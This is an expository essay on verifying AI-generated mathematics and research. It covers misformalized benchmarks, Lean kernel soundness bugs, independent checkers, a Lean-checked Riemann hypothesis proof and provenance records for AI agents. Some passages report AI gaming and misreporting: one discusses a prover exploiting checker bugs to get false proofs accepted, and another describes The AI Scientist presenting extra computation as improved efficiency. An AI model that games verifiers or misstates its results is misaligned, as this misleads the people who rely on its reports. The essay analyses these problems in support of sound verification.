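Researchers test AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other groups have copied and edited these collections, so the audit covered 13 released versions with 10,318 statements in total.

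Some programs written in Lean search formal statements for risky patterns. When a program finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the denominator can't be zero, and reports the statement only if it can't find a proof. Other programs look for concrete numbers that refute a theorem or for hypotheses that can't all be true at once.

The programs reported 4,833 findings, and the computer could certify the fault in 398 of them. Half of these (199) were axioms in ProverBench, which a prover could simply cite. Another 79 were counterexamples.

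These numbers are not error rates, because the same fault can count several times if it appears in several versions, and many of the uncertified findings are warnings about statements that may be fine. The programs also miss any statement that is sensible in itself but differs from the original problem.

The faults distorted the scores of AI provers in both directions. Two provers attempted 20 statements with certified faults, before and after the statements were corrected. Neither solved any of the faulty versions, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. When other researchers had earlier repaired ProofNet statements that were too weak, the provers' pass rates fell. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

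### What Erdős meant

Many of the documented cases involve problems posed by Paul Erdős, partly because AI systems have attempted so many of them. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the online catalogue of them, had to work out the most sensible version.

In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, the mathematician Boris Alexeev reports several misstated problems encountered while using Aristotle to formalize solutions. The Lean version of Problem 480 mistakenly required m, rather than n, to be nonzero, and Aristotle found a counterexample that depended on this error. Problem 56 has a genuine counterexample from 1994 in which one parameter is 212, but Aristotle found a trivial one with numbers like 2 because the stated conjecture omitted a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted.

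Problem 124 attracted more attention. In November 2025 Aristotle proved it without human help, and news spread that AI had solved a problem open for almost 30 years. Erdős and three co-authors had posed the question in 1996, and Erdős restated it in 1997 with different hypotheses. Aristotle had proved the 1997 version. In the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom wrote that this version was about as hard as a competition problem and that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder original. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997.

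*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) shows how common this can be. The team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in ordinary language, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Mathematicians gave a definite verdict on 200 of its answers and found 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those answered the question Erdős intended. The other 50 proved a different reading of it, often a trivial one. Aletheia had not been given the catalogue's conventions, so it often chose the wrong meaning of a technical term. Formalizing the 50 proofs would not have exposed the problem, because they were correct.

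An easy proof arouses suspicion that the problem was misstated, but Aletheia's solution to Problem 75 was not easy. The catalogue had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, which had mistakenly left out a limit on the size of the graph. The team learned this only after consulting outside experts.

Sometimes an informal statement has no single correct reading. Problem 741, which DeepMind's Lean-based search worked on, asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for a second, while a third remains open. It also reports that the nine statements the system resolved belong to seven problems, four of which were unambiguously settled.

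### The unit-distance counterexample

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had proposed in 1946 that n points have at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1, for some constant C. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows. OpenAI's construction produces at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for arbitrarily large n, where δ is a fixed positive number, so its exponent does not approach 1. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter, human-checked version of the argument.

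*Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post by Kevin Buzzard on the Xena Project blog, describes what happened next. Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has long argued that mathematicians should use Lean, first asked whether a Lean proof existed. None did, but within a week the company Logical Intelligence wrote that its system had formalized the whole paper. Buzzard and a colleague, Thomas Browning, read the code. It proved only that the counterexample exists if a deep theorem of number theory from the 1960s holds. A full proof of that theorem takes more than 100 pages, and Mathlib did not contain one.

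Logical Intelligence was open about this. Its *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) first announces that the company had formally verified the result, then explains further down that the 33,087-line proof assumes two textbook theorems. The system had started with about 30 such assumptions and proved or avoided all but these two. Mathematicians accept both theorems, so the conditional result was strong evidence.

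Even so, a conditional proof gives people more to check, because they must read the statement of each assumed theorem as well as the final one. If an assumption is false as written, the whole result may be as empty as the twin prime example. Buzzard did find errors in how the system's first attempt stated the assumed theorems, and the company had the system correct them in a second round.

Two further Lean proofs followed in June. On June 11, AI systems took one working day to formalize a much simpler argument by the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Its description, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, makes clear that the theorem is weaker than OpenAI's. It shows that for every C some set of points exceeds the bound, which refutes what Erdős wrote in 1946, but it does not provide the fixed δ. On June 26, Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced a proof of the full result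 with no assumptions beyond the standard axioms. The company's Sol model had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, compared with the 2.3 million lines in Mathlib, which took nine years to write.

By the end of June, three different formal theorems could each be described as a machine-checked disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and a reader had to look at the statements to tell them apart.

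### How well the remedies work

The obvious remedy is to keep the statement short and have experts read it. In July 2026 a mathematician sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written answer to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard declined to read it and asked for a Lean version, and four hours later he received one of 1,076 lines. He took less than five minutes to confirm that the theorem used only concepts from Mathlib, that it stated the right result and that the proof compiled.

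Expert reviewers still miss errors in formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) presents Lean statements of the main results of 50 recent papers in one of the field's top journals. The team spent ten months writing the statements, and specialists reviewed each one in depth. AI models then audited the files for the team and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. For seven other papers, they found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one bound contained the logarithm of a quantity that the paper allowed to equal 1, where the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails. The team corrected everything before release, and nobody has found another misformalization since.

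Shared definitions reduce what each reader has to check. Mathlib's definitions have had community review, and many theorems already rely on them. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) reuses an existing public definition of "powerful", copied character for character, and examines its edge cases. A number is powerful if every prime factor divides it at least twice, and the conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. The definition counts 0 and 1 as powerful, but this doesn't affect the conjecture, because any triple that starts at 0 or 1 includes 2, which is not powerful.

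Authors can also test a statement by proving simple facts about it. For the false `twin_primes`, one test is to replace p + 2 with p + 1. Above 2, no two consecutive numbers are both prime, so the altered theorem should be false. The same one-line proof still works, so the formal statement must be faulty. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 formal statements, 36% of which are such tests or basic facts about definitions. DeepMind also runs AlphaProof on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and most of what it finds turns out to be misformalizations. By October 2026 the project had merged 511 corrections, according to Browning and colleagues. However, tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, and an automated prover reveals a wrong statement only if it can prove or disprove that statement. A case like Problem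 75, where the wrong version is also a serious problem, can pass both checks.

Another remedy is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original informal statement. A faithful translation of `twin_primes` would read: "for every N there is a number p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime." The odd "if" might alert a reader. But an AI translator that relied on the theorem's name could easily write out the twin prime conjecture instead, and a translator that shares the first model's misunderstanding would repeat it.

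Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested a similar check, in which models compared 92 problems directly with their formal versions. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so people would have to sort through about three false alarms for each real error. The newer models that audited the *Annals* statements found faults that expert review confirmed, which suggests that such checks have become more useful. People made the final decision in both projects.

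Published standards address a different weakness, which is that whoever writes the proof often writes the statement too. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, called for public challenge files for open problems, so that everyone tries to prove the same formal statement. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof worked much like this. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took the statement already in DeepMind's collection and changed only technical details such as notation. The system therefore could not have adjusted the statement to suit its proof. Preregistration is supposed to protect experiments in the same way. Mathlib likewise contains a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Elliot Glazer, who took part in Rute's discussion, thought people had already scrutinized it thoroughly by December 2025.

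A formal statement that stays the same throughout can still be wrong. *h1* (2026), which presents an AI prover, reports that two of its eight results on open problems came only after someone corrected the formal statement. It also lists the exact variant of the problem that each proof settles. Doing this for Problem 124 would have prevented much of the confusion over it.

### Does this bring back the old fallibility?

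A sceptic could object that machine checking only moves the problem, because people still have to read the formal statement and can misread it. The concern is reasonable, since 11 of 50 carefully reviewed statements contained mistakes.

With machine-checked proofs, people have far less to read. Twelve referees spent years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not finish checking it. The formal statement of the unit-distance result is a few lines long, plus a definition that counts the pairs, while the proof has 1.2 million lines. Dozens of people can read a few lines closely, test them and argue about them. Once they agree on the statement, they don't need to read the proof, however long or ugly it is.

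This advantage shrinks when the definitions are new, because a reader has to check every definition the statement depends on. *OEIS Open* considers misformalization fairly unlikely for conjectures about integer sequences, which mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, and more of a risk where a statement rests on a long chain of definitions. Much current research depends on such chains. Browning and colleagues rated 207 *Annals* papers by how hard it would be to state their main theorems in Lean. They rated 40 at the easiest level, where Mathlib already has every definition, and stated the theorems from 36 of them. They stated none from the 74 papers at the two hardest levels. For 30 of those papers, writing the definitions would be a major research project. In areas such as symplectic geometry, Mathlib often lacks the concepts needed to state a theorem.

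AI systems can write the missing definitions, but Browning and colleagues insist that each would still need careful review. That work is slow at first, but every later theorem that uses a reviewed definition benefits. Ordinary research papers gain less, because many of their lemmas use definitions that only one paper needs. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow argued that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a preprint's lemma matches its Lean version, even with a cooperative author. He suggested setting that problem aside and starting with famous conjectures, whose meaning many people already know.

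## Whether the checker can be trusted, and how the Riemann hypothesis proof was certified

Once readers agree that a formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, they need to trust only the proof assistant that accepted the proof, not the proof's author. This means trusting the assistant's system of logic, the kernel that applies the logic, the software around the kernel, and the computer that runs it all.

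### What can go wrong besides the statement

The logic itself could allow a proof of a false statement. A single contradiction would make every statement provable, true or false. In 1901 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes two solutions from the same decade. Ernst Zermelo wrote axioms for set theory that rule out such sets, and Russell developed type theory, in which trying to define one is a syntax error. Lean uses a modern type theory. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory of this kind, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Mathematicians who accept those axioms have little additional reason to worry about Lean's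 logic.

Even if the logic is sound, the kernel that applies it can have a *soundness bug*, a mistake in its code that lets the kernel accept a proof of something false.

The kernel also relies on other software, including the compiler that turned its source code into a program and the libraries that handle text, numbers and memory. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a short, nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked. Ilunga, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, traced this to a fault in a basic text-handling routine outside the kernel while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the fault, which the developers have since fixed.

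Finally, a memory fault can corrupt a value during a check. Repeating the check on another machine is a good defence, since a random fault is very unlikely to have the same effect twice.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that is applied repeatedly to a positive whole number, halving it if it is even and tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found an exception.

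On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported a soundness bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report and released a corrected version the same day.

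Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had omitted a check when it processed one kind of definition. He classes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in the logic. The part of Lean that normally prepares proofs for the kernel would have caught the bad definition, so the bug gives little reason to doubt theorems proved in the ordinary way. It does matter for proofs by untrusted authors because, according to the Lean release notes (2026), the bug could get past Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for such proofs.

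Some users suggested restricting the kind of code that had made the false proof possible. De Moura rejected this because a malicious author could get around any such restriction. The kernel has to reject bad input without relying on untrusted software.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon found several other programming mistakes in the kernel by searching it with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's release notes for August 10, 2026 list fixes for five soundness faults, including the Collatz one, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five could also get past Comparator unless the user ran an external checker as well.

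Other proof assistants had similar trouble. In early 2026, people using Claude found seven bugs in Rocq, an older system formerly called Coq. Joachim Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean had gone many years with very few soundness bugs, until AI models became good at finding them.

### Several checkers and a trusted statement

The main defence is to have several programs check the same proof. Lean can export a proof as a file that contains only definitions, statements and proof terms. Kernels written by other people can then check the file without running any of the author's code.

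Since October 2026, Lean has come with four such kernels in addition to its own, and one command runs them all.

| Checker | Origin | What it may have in common with others |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers, in C++ | Its design, which others have followed |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey, in Rust | Lean's logic, but separate code |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro, in Lean | Much of the official kernel's design, and Lean's compiler |
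| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Breitner, in Lean | Lean's compiler and supporting libraries |
| con-ron | AI translation of con-leche, in Rust | Con-leche's algorithm, but not Lean's compiler |

Con-leche comes with a proof of its own correctness. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), so if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of a falsehood. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof and also answers doubts about Lean's logic.

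This guarantee has two gaps. The official kernel checked the correctness proof, so someone who distrusts that kernel can't fully rely on the proof. Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program, could also have a bug. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler too.

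Extra kernels can't detect that an author has changed the theorem, so somebody still has to compare the theorem with a trusted statement, for example by using Comparator. Con-leche now has a mode that makes the same comparison with separate code, so users no longer depend on one program for this step either.

### When two checkers agree

Nanoda accepted Kumar's proof because of a bug unrelated to the one the proof exploited in Lean's kernel. The official kernel never examined a faulty step in the proof, while nanoda examined the step but failed to reject it. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported Lean's, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though de Moura notes that Kumar can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

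Agreement between two checkers is stronger evidence against an honest mistake than against a deliberate attempt to get past them. Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of containing an undiscovered soundness bug, and that the chances are independent. The chance that both have one is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. An honest author's mistake gets through only if it also happens to trigger both bugs, so that risk is far below 1%. An author who is looking for a way past the checkers may be able to write a proof that triggers both, so the risk is up to 1%. If one checker copies the relevant code from the other, both have the same bug, and the risk rises to up to 10%.

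Lean4lean, for example, had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of the definitions involved was ported from that kernel. Carneiro has been working for years on a proof that lean4lean is correct, and de Moura expects that finishing the relevant part would have exposed the bug.

An AI system could behave like the second author without intending to deceive. If its only goal is to make the checker accept a proof, exploiting a bug in the checker would work as well as finding a valid proof. Breitner considers this theoretical so far, having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. But developers train models using the checker's results, and rewarding false proofs that it accepts would encourage more of them.

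### Weak foundations or fast repairs?

The events of 2026 can be read as evidence that the foundations were weaker than users believed. Lawrence Paulson, who maintains the blog Machine Logic, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Mathematicians often define objects recursively, such as the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1. Lean's kernel has complicated built-in rules for such definitions. Isabelle and HOL Light, two other proof assistants, derive them outside the kernel from a few simple axioms. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. Paulson notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or the related HOL4 to anyone who cares about soundness above all.

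Paulson is also sceptical of independent checkers. He did not know of any case in which one had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and in the Collatz case nanoda had failed as well. De Moura partly answered this two days later, reporting that nanoda correctly rejected the faults Selsam's search had found in the official kernel. But those bugs came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker would stop a false proof in practice.

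The same events can be read as a success for error correction. Diagnosing the false disproof took three days, and fixing the bug took another hour. Less than three months later Lean had a verified kernel, most of it written by the same kind of AI system that had been finding the bugs. Breitner only started experimenting with the approach on July 30.

After a kernel bug is fixed, users can also recheck every stored proof with the new version and find any that depended on the bug. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. But when Voevodsky found the false lemma in his own paper, nobody could test every paper that had relied on it.

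On balance the second reading has better support, at least for bugs that somebody reports. The fix came within an hour of Gopinathan's report, but the bug had gone unnoticed until then. Kumar published the false proof, but someone who found a similar bug and kept quiet could use it until another person found it. Verified kernels reduce that risk more than quick patches do, because they rule out whole classes of mistakes before anyone finds a particular one.

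Large proofs are increasingly hard to check independently. De Moura mentions one Lean project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He writes that external kernels can't yet handle developments on that scale. If people skip these kernels because running them takes too long, the largest AI-written proofs will get the weakest checking.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

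Mathematicians needed the new kernels five weeks after de Moura announced them. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the distribution of the primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its predicted value. Thousands of published results depend on the hypothesis.

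On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the release contained 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines of Lean, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. There was no readable paper. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version drafted with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and admitted to not having mastered large parts of the argument.

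Referees could not have evaluated the proof in the usual way. The author was not impartial either, since the proof was released a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The machine checks therefore had to provide all the evidence that the proof was correct.

Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask before believing an AI-generated Lean proof. He was responding to OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of which included some Lean code. Nobody had yet asked all four questions about many of those papers, but people began asking them about the Riemann hypothesis proof immediately.

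Buzzard's list starts with whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, present. In ordinary notation, it reads:

> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

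Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes the one point where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. This is the classical hypothesis, and experts had studied its Lean definition long before the proof existed.

Many AI-generated proofs are harder to assess on this point. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, but its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them absent from Mathlib. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean" could easily assume so.

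Volunteers also found indirect evidence that the Riemann hypothesis had been stated correctly. According to Maier, they combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors that is known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. An empty or accidentally weakened version of the hypothesis would probably not have been enough to derive it.

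Next, the code has to compile. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also recommends isolating the code before compiling it, since an AI-generated program could in theory delete the user's files.

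Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the release. He also confirmed that the final theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Maier adds that one of the builds ran in isolation from the network and the rest of the machine.

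Buzzard's third question is whether the code proves the theorem it appears to prove. An author could, for example, alter Mathlib's definition of the zeta function without changing its name. Sutherland compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical. Members of the Lean community wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Checks with Comparator and with con-leche's comparison mode both showed that Alpöge's theorem matched the challenge file.

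The proof could still have exploited a bug in the kernel. Sutherland had compiled the proof in Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the text-handling fault that Ilunga described, so checks by other software were especially useful. Lean's kernel rechecked all 175,187 compiled files and accepted them. Nanoda took 28 minutes to accept the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, and con-leche took just over three minutes. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

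The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean returned no verdict because they did not support one of the types in the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof, and none of the checkers rejected it.

On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favour and expressed "full confidence" that it was correct. The statement lists Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party programs among the checkers that had accepted the exported file. According to Maier, however, the official kernel's slower runs on the full exported proof, including those inside Comparator, were still going the next morning, although it had by then accepted every compiled file.

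A much shorter proof soon made that difference unimportant. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that its theorem statements were identical to the originals. Rubinstein ran Comparator in its strictest mode. After five hours, it had confirmed the statements, and all six kernels it used (two versions of Lean's own kernel and the four others in the table) had accepted the proof.

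Claude worked on several of these checks as well as on the proof. It wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their tests. The result depends on programs that anyone can run, and one of them, nanoda, is Chris Bailey's separate work. Claude's involvement would be a serious weakness if the result depended instead on its judgment of the mathematics. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for checking it.

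Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among, say, the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The proof does not cover the wider family of functions for which mathematicians often use the term "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

The checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last.

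Because Alpöge released only Lean code and no manuscript, readers at least could not mistake a written proof for the one Lean checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.

### A human-written draft on the same day

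On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that proposed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), he wrote that the work was done entirely without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's doctoral supervisor, had been reading the draft closely for months and had given extensive feedback, and so far it looked good. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to improve the writing, and to show the draft to more experts before announcing it.

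About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported finding problems in the proof with the help of different AI models.

Vakil had called the draft a proposed proof and had asked readers to check it and fill any small gaps, so this was not a case of AI refuting in a day what an expert had accepted over months. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) also advises against taking the reported errors at face value. Its author, the number theorist Frank Calegari, had received several AI analyses reporting "serious" errors, but he finds that ChatGPT often raises serious objections to mistakes that are easy to fix. He doubted the draft for other reasons.

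An expert deciding whether an AI model has found a real gap in Masullo's draft has to understand the passage, judge the objection, and work out whether the argument can be repaired. Even if every objection failed, someone would still have to read the remaining pages. Nobody had to review Alpöge's 17 million lines this way, because the kernels had checked every step. Vakil hoped that someone would formalize Masullo's draft too. A successful formalization would settle whether the proof works, and a failed attempt could show Masullo which steps need repair.

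## Recording every step of a study

Lean could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without any account of how Claude found it. Judging a statistical result depends much more on knowing how it was produced. If a team reports that text-message reminders raised flu vaccination by six percentage points, a reader needs to know which patients the team left out and how many other analyses it tried first, and can't work out either from the number itself. AI systems make these details easier to record, because software carries out most of their steps and can store each one as it happens.

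### What to record

Suppose an AI agent analyses the reminder study. To rerun its analysis, someone needs the exact versions of the data, the code and the software environment, including every library the code uses. They also need the random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which a program generates its "random" choices. With the same seed, a program that shuffles patients into groups will produce the same groups again.

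*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) lists what agents add to this: the model's name and version, the date of access, the settings that control how much its answers vary, and an archive of every prompt and output. The exact wording of prompts matters because even trivial changes to their formatting moved scores by up to 76 points in tests cited in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026). The archive should also hold the agent's tool calls (each search, query or program it ran) and their results, including failed runs.

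Each decision needs its own entry in the record. When a model's output determines what happens next, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends storing the exact input, the model's confidence, the rule that turned its output into a decision, and the resulting action. For example, if the agent removes appointments that a classifier rates as more than 90% likely to be duplicates, the entry should include the 90% threshold and the classifier's rating for each appointment.

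### Tracing a number back

These files are of little use unless a reader can see how they fit together. The usual standard for linking them is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three kinds of item: entities, such as a data file; activities, such as running a script; and agents, the people or programs responsible. Labelled links connect these items into a provenance graph, which can show that a script run *used* one file and *generated* another. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by treating prompts and responses as entities and each call to a model as an activity.

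With invented details, a reader could trace the six points back like this:

1. Run 14 of the analysis script generated the figure at 16:20.
2. Run 14 used a final file of 1,870 patients.
3. A cleaning step generated that file at 15:55. It used the clinic's export of 2,000 patients and a list of 130 patients to exclude.
4. A call to a language model generated the exclusion list at 15:40. Its prompt contained the output of run 13.
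5. Run 13, at 15:10, used all 2,000 patients and found an effect of two points.

The exclusions may still be justified, but the reader now knows that the agent chose them after seeing a weaker result.

Content hashes make the links reliable. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing a single patient's entry would give a different string. If the record of run 14 includes the hash of the final file, anyone can confirm that they have the same file. The Institute for Replication teams that suspected some packages had changed after publication could have checked this way. A hash can't show that the original data were genuine.

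A team controls the clocks on its own computers, so it could falsify the timestamps that show the order of events. Sending each file's hash to an outside registry as soon as the run ends provides stronger evidence, because the registry's record shows that the file existed by the date the hash arrived.

Souza and colleagues designed their system for cases such as a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an AI agent chooses the settings for each layer. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through the rest of the print. With the graph, an engineer can trace a bad layer back to the prompt that led to it, or find every later layer that a bad decision changed.

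### Linking claims to evidence

A record of actions can be accurate while the paper's conclusion is wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning studies and writes them up. Its task was to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but also used more computation, and the paper presented this as improved training efficiency. A log could list every run correctly without revealing this error, because the error is in how the paper described the results.

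Rasheed and colleagues therefore want each important claim linked to the evidence for it and any evidence against it. They propose measuring how many claims have such links, whether the linked evidence supports the claims, whether conflicts are visible, and how much work an audit takes.

Symposium, the shared history for AI agents that Pratt designed, builds these links into the record. An agent can cite a single table cell as evidence, but only if whoever published the table declared that content usable as evidence. The agent must explain why the cell bears on the claim and can specify what value would have counted against it. Software rejects entries with missing fields or broken citations, but only a reader can judge whether the reasoning is good.

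Pratt's worked example uses invented data about MYC, a protein, in lung cancer cells. After a treatment that suppresses MYC, its reported level is below 0.1 of the level in the original cells. The entry for this result links to an analysis, which links to the raw measurements and a calibration. The treated cells gave a signal of 190, far below the 2,840 from the weakest calibration sample. According to the calibration entry, the analysis assigns a nominal floor of 0.1 to any signal that weak, so the 0.1 was not measured.

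A reader who follows the links one step further finds a mistake. The calibration is supposed to be a rising line, fitted to the MYC signal divided by the signal of a second protein in the same sample. For the four calibration samples, this ratio is about 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.27. It hardly changes while the amount of material rises eightfold, so these data can't produce the line in the record. An AI agent generated the example, and Pratt doesn't claim that its methods are correct. Although the complete record didn't prevent the error, it lets a reader find it with a calculator.

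*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) makes an economic case for such links. Authors know which evidence supports which claim, but prose leaves much of this implicit, so every reviewer has to work it out again. Ma proposes that authors publish each paper with a "blueprint", a graph of the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to plan Lean proofs. No kernel can check this kind of blueprint, so a person or an AI model has to judge whether the evidence supports each claim.

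### Adam and Eve

Researchers built automatic record-keeping into laboratory robots long before language models could do research. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes Adam, a robot that began work at the end of 2005. Adam formed hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes, then tested them by growing yeast strains. It could start about 1,000 experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*.

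*On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) describes the detailed record as a natural by-product of the way such robots work. Adam's record covers 9,312 units of research, arranged in a tree ten levels deep, and takes up several hundred megabytes. A reader can go from the whole investigation to the study of one enzyme, then to the gene YER152C, to a test of adding the nutrient lysine, and to a single repeat of that test with more than 300 readings. The team left out details such as the movements of the robot's arms because a complete record would have been harder to use.

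The record was good enough for a second study that needed no new experiments. King and colleagues reused Adam's growth measurements and found that yeast generally grew better after losing a non-essential enzyme.

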